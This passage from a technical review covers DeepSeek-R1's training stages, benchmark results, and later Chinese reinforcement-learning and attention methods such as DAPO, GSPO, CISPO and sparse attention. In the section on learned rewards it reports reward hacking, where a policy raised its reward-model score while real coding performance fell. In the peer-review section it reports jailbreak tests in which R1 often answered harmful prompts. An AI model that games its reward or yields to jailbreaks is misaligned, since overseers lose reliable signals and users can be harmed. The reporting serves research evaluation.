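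4. **Second reinforcement learning stage.** This ran for 1,700 steps. Rules again scored the reasoning questions, while learned reward models scored general answers for helpfulness and safety during the last 400 steps.

For the third stage, DeepSeek returned to V3-Base instead of continuing to train the second-stage model. The final R1 therefore benefited from the first round of reinforcement learning only through written examples.

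DeepSeek added the cold start mainly for commercial reasons. Users prefer reasoning that reads like a person thinking aloud, so R1's reasoning uses "I" where R1-Zero's tended to use "we" or avoid the first person. Guo and colleagues caution that this style may lead users to trust the model too much. They also caution that the style reflects DeepSeek's engineering and is not evidence of human-like intelligence.

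DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. The scores below are percentages, except for the Codeforces rating. The last column gives scores for the December 2024 version of o1 for comparison.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Cold start | First RL stage | 800,000 samples | Final R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 | – |
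| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 | 2061 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | – |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 | – |

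The cold start made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, a drop the paper attributes to the small number of examples. The first reinforcement learning stage recovered most of those points. The 800,000 samples helped most with code editing, and the final stage helped most with open-ended answers. The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in the final stage, more than in any earlier stage, although the paper calls that stage's gains in code and mathematics marginal.

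Compared with R1-Zero, the final R1 is far better at programming and general tasks, but only two points better on AIME. It is worse on the science questions and on the Chinese olympiad. There are two possible reasons, neither of which DeepSeek tests. R1-Zero finished its training with a limit of 65,536 tokens per attempt, while R1's first reinforcement learning stage allowed half as many. Fine-tuning for readable reasoning may also have removed some useful behaviors.

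### How R1 compared with o1

R1 and o1 were about equal on competition mathematics and programming contests. R1's 0.6-point lead on AIME 2024 amounts to less than a fifth of one problem. o1 was ahead on science and code editing, and well ahead on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where it scored 47.0% to R1's 30.1%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports instead of testing the two models side by side, because o1's API was hard to reach from mainland China.

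AIME 2024 is also not an ideal test for R1. The exam took place before July 2024, when V3-Base's training data ends, so that data could include discussions of its problems. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this can't catch paraphrases. The team also used AIME to choose between designs during development.

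The 2025 exam is a better test because it came after R1's training. R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems on average and o1 solved 12.0, while V3, DeepSeek's ordinary model built on the same base, solved 3.3. R1's score of about 75% is a little lower than on the 2024 exam, but most of its improvement over V3 is clearly real.

### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards and search

DeepSeek tried both a verifier for every step and a search over partial answers, but used neither in R1.

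DeepSeek's main objection to learned reward models is reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The R1 paper documents a case with DeepSeek's own helpfulness reward model, built from 66,000 pairs of answers, with V3 judging which answer in each pair was better. DeepSeek had taken precautions against known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. But as training against this reward model continued, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training.

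Snell and colleagues had seen something similar in a fixed model when their search found text that the verifier overrated. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because each update makes the exploit more common. A comparison with a known answer is much harder to fool. DeepSeek also found it safe to have a language model compare a short answer with a reference answer, which allows for differences in wording. Neither check works for essays and other tasks with no single right answer, and DeepSeek describes large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open problem.

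A process reward model scores each step, but in general reasoning it is hard to define a step and to tell whether it is right. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. DeepSeek found these models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation.

DeepSeek used Monte Carlo tree search, which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had used to play Go. The method explores possible continuations and uses a value model to decide which to pursue. DeepSeek had the model divide its answers into steps, searched for solutions, trained the model and the value model on the results, and repeated the process. Go has a limited number of legal moves in each position, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. The team therefore limited how many continuations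 the search could try at each point, which sometimes left the search stuck on poor solutions. The value model was also hard to train well enough for each round to improve on the last.

Guo and colleagues say that these failures do not prove the approaches can't work. The paper gives few details of either attempt and no scores, so readers can't judge how close either came to working. However, R1 reached o1's level in mathematics without using either approach.

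### DeepSeek's own analysis of test-time compute

R1 generally thinks longer on harder problems, without a preset length. DeepSeek measured this on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them on average, using a mean of 8,793 thinking tokens. It used fewer than 7,000 on the easiest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. A question like "1 + 1" took fewer than 100 tokens, but DeepSeek had deliberately included short answers to simple sums in the cold-start data, so R1 did not learn this through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 still sometimes thinks too long about simple questions.

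GPT-4o solved 24.7% of the same problems with an average of 711 tokens. Voting among 16 of its answers barely helped, even though the 16 answers together used more tokens than one R1 answer. On AIME 2024, voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. According to the paper, this is because separate attempts can't build on each other, while a model reasoning in one long chain can notice a mistake and correct it.

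This explanation is plausible, but the models compared come from different companies and differ in much more than reasoning length. V3 would have been a better baseline because it shares R1's base model. It scores 39.2% on AIME 2024, so the gap that longer reasoning could account for is smaller. The link between difficulty and length is also only a correlation. Measuring what longer thinking contributes requires varying the length on the same problem, as the s1 project did with budget forcing.

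Long reasoning and repeated sampling can also work together. A majority vote raised R1's AIME 2024 score from 79.8% to 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. At least one of 64 attempts was right on 27 problems (90.0%), which is the most that any rule for choosing among those attempts could score. When R1 can solve an AIME problem at all, its most common answer is therefore nearly always the right one. The gap between voting and perfect selection was much larger for the small Llama model that Brown and colleagues tested on MATH.

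### Distillation compared with direct reinforcement learning

Training one model on another's output is called distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 samples from R1's third stage, with no reinforcement learning afterwards, and released them along with R1. To test whether a small model could do as well with reinforcement learning instead of distillation, the team also trained Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 reinforcement learning steps on mathematics, code and science questions.

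| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Distillation clearly outperformed reinforcement learning at 32 billion parameters. On AIME, even the distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, though it did not on the other two tests. The smallest distilled model beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but was far behind it on science and programming.

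The comparison is fair for someone who already has R1, which anyone could download. It leaves out the cost of training R1 itself, and no distilled model in this experiment matched R1. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is the economical choice for small models, but that progress beyond the best existing models may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning. They did not try applying reinforcement learning to the distilled models, although they expected it to help substantially.

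This finding probably mattered more to laboratories with few chips than R1's own scores did, because once one group releases a strong reasoning model, others can copy much of its ability with ordinary fine-tuning.

### What peer review added, and what is still unpublished

R1 was the first widely known large language model to go through formal peer review. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to describe the model in less human terms and to say more about its training data and safety. The enlarged paper also includes the settings for each stage and a table listing the training cost as $294,000, excluding the base model. These details let other groups attempt the method without guessing. Reviewers check the description and the evidence but do not normally repeat a training run, so only replication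 can confirm the result.

DeepSeek tested R1's safety by combining harmful questions with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. R1 gave an unsafe answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 36.4% for V3 and 30.4% for GPT-4o. An external filter, which uses V3 to review suspicious conversations, reduced R1's rate to 4.3%. DeepSeek runs this filter on its own service, but people who download the model have to add one themselves. DeepSeek rates R1's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is roughly true for harmful questions asked directly, which drew unsafe answers 25.2% of the time from R1 and 22.0% from GPT-4o, but not for jailbreaks. GPT-4o's figures include the effect of any external protections OpenAI applies, which may explain part of the difference.

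DeepSeek has published the weights of R1-Zero, R1 and the six distilled models, together with code to run them. It has not published the training code or the full training data. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* article, mentions only a "data sample". In the enlarged paper, the team promises the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data at an address that still reads "xxx". The team also says it attached the data for the review, so the reviewers may have seen material that the public can't.

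The published numbers also leave the size of the training set unclear. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions in total. The paper equates this with 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions. However, the reasoning categories it lists add up to fewer than 90,000. The list may describe a later set used for R1, but outsiders can't check this without the data.

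Even less is public about the pre-training data. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reproduces the company's own statements, which mention web pages, e-books and licensed datasets in general terms. A commentary in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, which its author introduces in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, argues that this lack of detail makes the work hard to reproduce and falls short of the standard expected of a major scientific paper.

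The criticism is fair if the goal is an exact reproduction. A group can still test the method with its own questions and a different base model, since the algorithm and the reward rules are public. But if the resulting model does worse than R1, the group can't easily tell whether the cause is its questions, its base model or an unpublished training detail.

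## How other Chinese laboratories changed the training algorithm

DeepSeek's results showed that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers could produce a strong reasoning model, but the method was hard to make reliable. Some models stopped improving early or wrote longer and longer text without getting better. In the worst cases, a model collapsed during training and never recovered. Several Chinese companies published fixes, most of which change GRPO or which attempts it learns from.

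### Kimi k1.5 and very long attempts

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published its own reasoning model within days of R1. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024 without a value model, a process reward model or Monte Carlo tree search. Like GRPO, its training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question. Two companies had come close to o1 in mathematics with similar, fairly simple methods, so R1's success probably didn't depend on anything peculiar to DeepSeek's setup.

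DeepSeek dropped the value model mainly to save compute. Du and colleagues suggest that even an accurate one might do harm. If a model takes a wrong step, notices the mistake and still reaches the right answer, a value model would score the wrong step negatively, and training would make such steps rarer. When only the final answer counts, training reinforces the whole chain, including the mistake and the recovery, so the model learns to work by trial and error. Du and colleagues report no experiment that tests this idea. DeepSeek's small comparison is consistent with it, since PPO improved when it relied less on the value model, but an inaccurate value model would have produced the same result.

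Long attempts also waste hardware, because in a simple training system most of the chips sit idle until the longest attempt finishes. Moonshot addressed this with partial rollouts. When an attempt reaches the round's token limit, the system saves the unfinished text and continues it in the next round. A single attempt can therefore contain text from several successive versions of the model.

Another problem was that the model's answers became longer than they needed to be. Du and colleagues added a reward for length, which depends on how an attempt compares with the others at the same question:

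$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

Here ℓ is the length of an attempt, and the minimum and maximum are the shortest and longest lengths in its group. If the attempts range from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, a right answer of 2,000 tokens gets +0.5, one of 4,000 gets +0.25 and one of 10,000 gets −0.5. A wrong answer gets λ only when λ is negative, so the model gets no bonus for a short wrong answer. The team trained without this penalty at first because the penalty slowed early learning.

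Moonshot also tried four ways to pass the long model's ability to a model that answers briefly:

- averaging the parameters of the long model and a shorter-answering one, with no further training
- sampling several answers to each question and fine-tuning on the shortest correct one
- training on pairs of answers, with the shortest correct one as the preferred answer and longer ones as the rejected answers
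- a second round of reinforcement learning with the length penalty and a lower limit on length

The last method gave the best trade-off. The resulting model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens per answer. That is 17 points below the long model but far above DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, which scored 39.2%. A model therefore keeps much of what it learns from long reasoning when it has to give shorter answers.

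### DAPO and the faults in plain GRPO

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, worked with Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong on a more direct test of DeepSeek's method. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, the base model that DeepSeek had trained to 47% on AIME 2024. Their first run reached only 30%. They suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its paper, and looked for the faults on their own.

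They made four changes to the algorithm, one of which has two parts. The table gives the score after they added each part to the ones above it.

| Version | Fault it addresses | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | – | 30% |
| + ignore attempts that hit the length limit | Sound reasoning punished for being cut off | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | Attempts become nearly identical | 38% |
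| + gradual penalty near the length limit | Answers run too long | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | Long answers count too little per token | 42% |
| + replace questions with uniform results | Many questions teach the model nothing | 50% |

**Length limits.** An attempt that reaches the length limit has no final answer, so the system scores it as wrong even if the reasoning was going well. Yu and colleagues first left such attempts out of the training update, which made training much more stable. They then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at the limit of 20,480. An answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5 from its score, which is otherwise 1 if right and −1 if wrong.

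**Clipping.** With the usual ε of 0.2, one set of attempts can raise a token's probability from 0.01 only to about 0.012, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted because its limit is 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. Likely tokens can therefore become near certain while unlikely ones barely move, and the model loses the variety it needs to find new solutions. The team kept the lower limit at 0.2 and raised the upper one to 0.28. Because increases compound, a token rising at the maximum rate would now need about 16 sets of attempts to go from 0.01 to 0.5, instead of about 22. DeepSeek later disclosed that it had used an ε of 10 for R1, which suggests that the upper limit was one of the missing details.

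The version of GRPO that Yu and colleagues started from averages the loss over the tokens within each attempt, then over the attempts, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. As a result, the model learns less from each step of a good long solution, and long stretches of gibberish get only a weak penalty per token. DAPO instead averages over all the tokens in the group. This added only one point, but the team says it made training more stable and the growth in answer length healthier. Another study, Dr. GRPO, examined the same bias in more detail.

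### A batch in which most questions teach nothing

DAPO's last change deals with questions that give GRPO no training signal because the model's attempts are all right or all wrong. Questions with only right attempts become more common as the model improves. If the model solves a question 95% of the time, all 16 attempts will be right in 44% of groups. At 99%, they will all be right in 85% of groups.

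DAPO draws 512 questions at a time and makes 16 attempts at each, for a total of 8,192. Suppose that late in training the model solves 320 of these questions every time and 64 never. The other 128 have mixed results. The 6,144 attempts at questions the model always or never solves, three quarters of the total, take as much computation per token to generate as the useful ones but contribute nothing. The system splits the batch into 16 updates of 512 attempts, so each update has about 128 useful attempts. The average signal falls to a quarter of its full size. Random error relative to the signal is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of useful attempts, so it roughly doubles.

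Yu and colleagues have the system discard questions whose attempts all get the same result and draw new ones until it has 512 with mixed results. If one question in four still gives mixed results, the system would have to try about 2,048 questions and generate 32,768 attempts. Every attempt in the update is then useful, and the relative error returns to its earlier level.

The fourfold increase in generation adds little time to each round, because the time depends mostly on the few longest attempts, and many additional shorter ones can run alongside them. In the team's comparison, the run with this change reached the same accuracy in fewer steps and less time. A system that kept all its chips busy would benefit less.

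Moonshot dealt with the same fault by favouring harder questions when selecting them, before the model attempts them. Its system records the success rate s for each question and draws questions in proportion to 1 − s. A question that the model solves 95% of the time comes up one eighteenth as often as one it solves 10% of the time. This avoids many useless attempts at easy questions. But a question the model never solves gets the highest weight, although it is just as useless to the algorithm as an easy one.

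### How far the DAPO results go

Replacing questions produced the largest gain in the table, at eight points, but it may not be the most important change, because Yu and colleagues added the parts in a single order and each gain depends on the parts already present. Replacing questions might have added less to plain GRPO, where training was unstable for other reasons. Removing one part at a time from the full system would help to separate their effects. The team averaged results over 32 answers to each exam question, which reduces random variation in answering but not variation between training runs.

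Yu and colleagues also say that DAPO beat DeepSeek's 47% by three points with half as many training steps. That margin is less than one problem on a 30-problem test, and each DAPO step requires more generated text because the system discards many attempts. DeepSeek's run covered code and science as well as mathematics, while DAPO trained only on mathematics.

The data may also have helped. The team rewrote about 17,000 problems so that every answer is a whole number, as on AIME. For example, where the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new question asks for the sum of 11, 2 and 6, which is 19. This makes automatic checking more reliable, but the table doesn't show how much it improved the results. DAPO's great advantage over the other company reports is that the team released both the data and the training code, so other groups can run the missing tests.

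### The four stages of Qwen3

With its Qwen3 models, released in spring 2025, Alibaba wanted one model that could either reason at length or answer immediately. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the flagship models went through four training stages after pre-training.

1. **Cold start.** Alibaba collected questions with checkable answers and removed those that an older model could solve without a chain of thought. QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba reasoning model, wrote solutions to the rest, and the team filtered out wrong, repetitive or lucky ones. It kept this stage short so as to leave room for reinforcement learning.
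2. **Reasoning reinforcement learning.** The team used GRPO on just 3,995 questions, which had to be new to the model, hard, varied and within its reach.
3. **Thinking mode fusion.** The team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of long reasoning and direct answers. A flag in the user's message selects the mode. In direct mode, the model sees an empty reasoning section and responds straight after it.
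4. **General reinforcement learning.** Hariri and colleagues list this as the last stage for the flagship models.

During the second stage, the largest Qwen3 model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps, whereas R1-Zero trained for 10,400. These step counts greatly overstate the efficiency of Qwen3's training, because the model was already strong when the stage began. It had learned from the solutions of QwQ-32B, which had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* also quotes the company's description of a pre-training stage with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. Alibaba used large batches with many attempts per question, so each of its steps probably involved much more computation than one of DeepSeek's.

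Only the two flagships, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, went through all four stages. The smaller models learned both modes from them by distillation, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes. Alibaba says this took a tenth of the GPU-hours of the full process and gave better pass@1 and pass@64 results. DeepSeek had also found that distillation gave better pass@1 results. Alibaba's pass@64 result indicates that the distilled models could also solve a wider range of problems when given many attempts.

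### GSPO: one ratio for the whole answer

The largest Qwen3 model is a mixture of experts, and GRPO training was prone to collapse on such models. After a collapse, going back to an earlier copy of the model and changing the settings did not help. Alibaba's *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., July 2025) traced the problem to the ratio that compares the current model with the one that wrote the attempt.

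The R1 paper defines this ratio for a whole attempt, but GRPO usually computes one for every token. The ratio comes from importance sampling, a way to estimate an average under one probability distribution from samples drawn under another. Each sample gets a weight equal to its new probability divided by its old one. The weights correct the estimate when there are many samples, but any single weight can be far off. GRPO has only one sampled token at each position. Zheng and colleagues argue that the weights therefore add noise instead of correcting the estimate, and that the noise builds up over long answers.

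Mixture-of-experts models make the ratios noisier still. For each token, a component called the router picks a few of the model's experts, such as 8 of 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. After a single update, about 10% of the experts the router picked for the same text were different. A token's probability can therefore jump because the token passed through different experts, even if the model has learned little about that token.

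Alibaba's first solution, Routing Replay, recorded which experts the old model had used and made the new one use the same ones when computing the ratio. GRPO then trained normally, at a cost in memory and communication. The second solution, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), replaces the token ratios with one ratio per answer:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

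The notation is the same as for GRPO, and |o| is the length of the attempt in tokens. GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose that in a correct answer of 1,000 tokens, a change of experts doubles the probability of five tokens and halves it for five others. Under GRPO, the first five exceed the upper limit and drop out of the update, while the other five count half as much as they should. Under GSPO, the changes cancel, so the ratio is exactly 1 and all 1,000 tokens count equally.

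The ratio is an average, so it stays very close to 1 and needs much tighter clipping limits. Alibaba used 0.0003 and 0.0004, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. At a ratio of 1.0004, a 1,000-token answer still becomes about 1.5 times as probable, and a 10,000-token answer about 55 times.

Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a model built from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using Routing Replay only for GRPO. GSPO's training stayed stable. It also learned faster on mathematics and programming for the same amount of computation, even though clipping removed around a hundred times as many tokens from its updates as from GRPO's. The team thinks this suggests that much of what GRPO learns from is noise.

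### Does the new ratio explain the result?

*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, separately supports the diagnosis. It also reports that changes in routing made the ratios erratic and caused bursts of clipping, and that these signs consistently came before a collapse.

It is less certain why GSPO works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B that kept GSPO's clipping of whole answers but removed the ratio as a weight. The learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. This makes sense because the tight clipping limits keep the ratio close to 1, so multiplying an update by it changes very little. The test was preliminary and used one mathematics dataset. Both versions gave all the tokens in an answer equal weight, so the test doesn't rule out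 that GRPO's unequal token weights do harm. But it suggests that GSPO works because it clips whole answers and drops GRPO's unequal token weights, not because it does importance sampling correctly.

Later papers also object to treating a long answer as a single unit. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) points out that the shared ratio hides differences between tokens, and that the tight clipping may slow learning. *VESPO* (2026) adds that taking a root of the ratio based on the answer's length biases the estimate. Both papers propose rival algorithms, so they may emphasize GSPO's faults, but these points follow from the formula.

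Other developers have nevertheless adopted GSPO. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trained models to review scientific papers and answer reviews, uses it because of GRPO's instability on large mixture-of-experts models. According to Hariri and colleagues, Alibaba's model card for Qwen3-Next, a later and sparser model, also credits GSPO with stable training.

### GLM-5: small mismatches and longer tasks

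The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, found another source of instability when training GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model released in February 2026. Developers usually generate attempts with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the system compares the two probabilities and drops a token from the update if one is more than twice the other.

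Z.ai kept GRPO's token ratios and used DAPO's clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28. But its reasoning stage was entirely on-policy, so each update used attempts from the current model. The new and old models are then the same at the start of an update, so the ratio starts at 1 and clipping should rarely matter. This avoids much of the problem that GSPO was designed to solve, but it means each attempt can be used only once.

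GLM-5 uses a form of attention developed by DeepSeek, in which a small component selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens for the model to attend to. The fast versions of this selection step could pick slightly different tokens from the same input on different runs, and training with them made performance fall sharply after only a few steps. Recording and replaying the selections, as Alibaba had done for the choice of experts, would have taken far too much storage. Z.ai solved the problem by using a slower version that always makes the same selection, and also froze the component's parameters.

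The reasoning stage mixed mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools, in roughly equal parts. For mathematics and science, the team chose questions that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could. Requiring that stronger models could solve the questions helps remove those with wrong answers or no solution, which a filter based only on GLM-4.7's failures would keep.

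In a further stage, Z.ai trained the model to carry out longer tasks with tools, using more than 10,000 software engineering environments as well as terminal and search tasks. Attempts at these tasks vary greatly in length, and waiting for the slowest would leave many chips idle, so Z.ai ran generation and training separately, with neither waiting for the other. As with Moonshot's partial rollouts, this means that some attempts come from outdated versions of the model. The system clips tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model generated them. After general reinforcement learning, a last round of distillation restored abilities that the model had lost in earlier stages.

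### What company reports can and cannot establish

These reports are good evidence that a method works on large models, which few university groups can afford to train, but much weaker evidence about why it works. Z.ai reports no reasoning-stage run without the mismatch filter, and Alibaba reports no Qwen3 flagship trained without the cold start. Companies have little reason to pay for a second large run just to learn which part of the method mattered.

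Companies also choose what to publish. Zheng and colleagues describe collapses that they could not reverse, but don't report how many occurred or how much computation these used. *Qwen3's Agentic Advance* lists the new training data and methods for the updated Qwen3 models of July 2025 as undisclosed, although Alibaba had named GSPO as the algorithm. Without the data, outsiders can't tell how much of an improvement came from better training questions.

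Moonshot, ByteDance, Alibaba and Z.ai used different update rules, but all compared attempts at the same question, relied on checked answers for reasoning and chose training questions of suitable difficulty. These shared features probably matter more than the choice of algorithm. ByteDance's first experiment also suggests this. It used the same base model and nominally the same algorithm as DeepSeek but scored 17 points lower, a gap twice the largest gain from any single change in DAPO.

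## Models built to make long reasoning cheaper

A model trained to reason at length uses more compute for every answer it gives and every attempt it makes during reinforcement learning. Chinese laboratories have tried to reduce this by redesigning attention, the part of the network that needs more compute as the text grows, and by training models to write less when a short chain of thought is enough.

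### What a 50,000-token chain costs

Attention is how a model uses earlier text. In each layer, the network turns every token into keys and values, which are lists of numbers, for a set of "heads" that work in parallel. To produce a new token, each head compares another list, the query, with the keys of all earlier tokens. It converts the resulting scores into weights and takes the weighted average of the values. The software keeps all the keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them. This store is the KV cache, and for a text of L tokens its size in bytes is

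$$\text{cache} = 2\, n_{\text{layers}}\, n_{\text{kv}}\, d\, b\, L$$

Here n_kv is the number of separate sets of keys and values in a layer, d is the length of each list and b is the number of bytes per number. The cache grows in proportion to L, but the computation for attention grows with its square, because each token looks back at L/2 others on average:

$$\text{attention operations} \approx 4\, n_{\text{layers}}\, n_{\text{heads}}\, d \cdot \frac{L^2}{2}$$

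The rest of the network needs about two operations per active parameter for each token, whatever the length.

R1 has 61 layers, 128 attention heads of 128 numbers each and 37 billion active parameters. If a model of that size used a common form of attention in which the heads share eight sets of keys and values, at two bytes per number, its cache would take 250 kilobytes per token, or 12.5 gigabytes for a chain of 50,000 tokens. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold the caches for six such chains, with no room left for the model. Attention over the whole chain would take about 5.0 × 10¹⁵ operations, and everything else about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Doubling the chain to 100,000 tokens would roughly triple the total number of operations.

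### Latent attention saves memory but not computation

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with its V2 model in May 2024, before o1, and R1 inherited it through V3. For each token, a layer stores one short list, the latent vector c, in place of the keys and values. A head's key is a fixed linear function of that vector, k = Wc, so the score for a query q is

$$q \cdot (Wc) = (W^{\top} q) \cdot c$$

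The software can therefore transform the query once and compare it with the stored vectors without rebuilding any keys. For each token, each of R1's 61 layers stores 512 numbers in this form plus 64 that encode the token's position, and all 128 heads share them. At 2 bytes per number, that comes to 576 × 61 × 2 bytes, or 70 kilobytes per token, and 3.5 gigabytes for the 50,000-token chain.

The comparisons require more computation, however, because each head now works with 576 numbers instead of 128. At the 50,000th token, R1's attention needs about 850 billion operations, compared with 200 billion for the ordinary design and 74 billion for the rest of the network. Latent attention lets a chip hold more long chains at once, but the computation for each chain still grows with the square of its length.

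### MiniMax-M1 and lightning attention

The Shanghai company MiniMax tried to remove the quadratic growth itself. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that uses lightning attention, a form of linear attention arranged to run fast on graphics chips. Linear attention leaves out the exponential that ordinary attention applies to each score. The sum over earlier tokens can then be regrouped:

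$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} (q_t \cdot k_s)\, v_s = S_t\, q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

S is a table of d × d numbers that the software updates at each token. Its size doesn't depend on the length of the text, so the 50,000th token takes no more computation than the tenth. A fixed table can't keep every detail of a long text, so MiniMax put one ordinary attention layer after every seven lightning layers, which leaves some quadratic growth. The company calculated that M1 needs 25% of R1's operations to generate 100,000 tokens, though running time may fall by less.

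MiniMax also changed the training algorithm. Words that mark a change of direction in the reasoning, such as "However" and "Wait", were rare in its base model. Under GRPO's clipping, these tokens hit the limit after the first update and dropped out of the later updates on the same attempts. DAPO had raised the upper limit to deal with a similar problem. MiniMax's algorithm, CISPO, never drops a token. It limits the token's weight instead:

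$$J = \text{average over tokens of}\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t)\, A \,\log \pi_\theta(o_t)$$

As before, ρ is the ratio of new to old probability and A is the advantage. Training treats the clipped ratio as a constant. If the limit is 1.28 and a token in a correct attempt has reached a ratio of 3, the token contributes nothing to the GRPO update, while CISPO still reinforces it with a weight of 1.28. In MiniMax's own comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps.

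The full reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 H800 chips. MiniMax put the rental cost at $534,700, or about $2 per chip per hour. That figure excludes the cost of training the base model.

MiniMax dropped the design in its next model, M2, which returned to ordinary attention in October 2025. The company explained that its hybrid models had matched ordinary attention on standard tests but fell behind on complex multi-step reasoning at larger scale. This is stronger evidence about the design than M1's benchmark scores, because a developer has little reason to give up its own more efficient design unless the loss is real. MiniMax kept looking for ways to reduce computation and published another method, *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the following June.

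### Sparse attention in DeepSeek-V3.2

Sparse attention applies the ordinary calculation to only some of the earlier tokens. DeepSeek added it to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, as Liu, Mei and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. For each new token t, the system works in three steps.

1. A small component, the "lightning indexer" (unrelated to lightning attention), scores every earlier token s:

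$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}\big(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s\big)$$

The sum runs over the indexer's own small heads, where w is the weight of each head and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The system then selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and the main attention uses only the latent vectors of those tokens.

At the 50,000th token, the main attention now takes about 35 billion operations instead of 850 billion, and the indexer adds about 50 billion lower-precision operations, which each take less compute. The indexer still processes every earlier token, so total compute still grows quadratically with sequence length, but at a much smaller scale. The cache doesn't shrink, because a later token may need any of the stored vectors.

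To teach the indexer which tokens matter, DeepSeek froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to predict how full attention distributed its weight across tokens. It then turned on token selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% of the number used to pre-train V3-Base.

V3.2-Exp, the first version with sparse attention, gives a fairly clean comparison with V3.1-Terminus, because DeepSeek changed nothing else in the architecture and used the same post-training strategy. Users rated the two models similarly in blind comparisons, and V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on an independent test of long documents. The extra training could have offset a small loss in quality, but a large loss is unlikely. Z.ai also chose this method for GLM-5, which suggests that it works outside DeepSeek.

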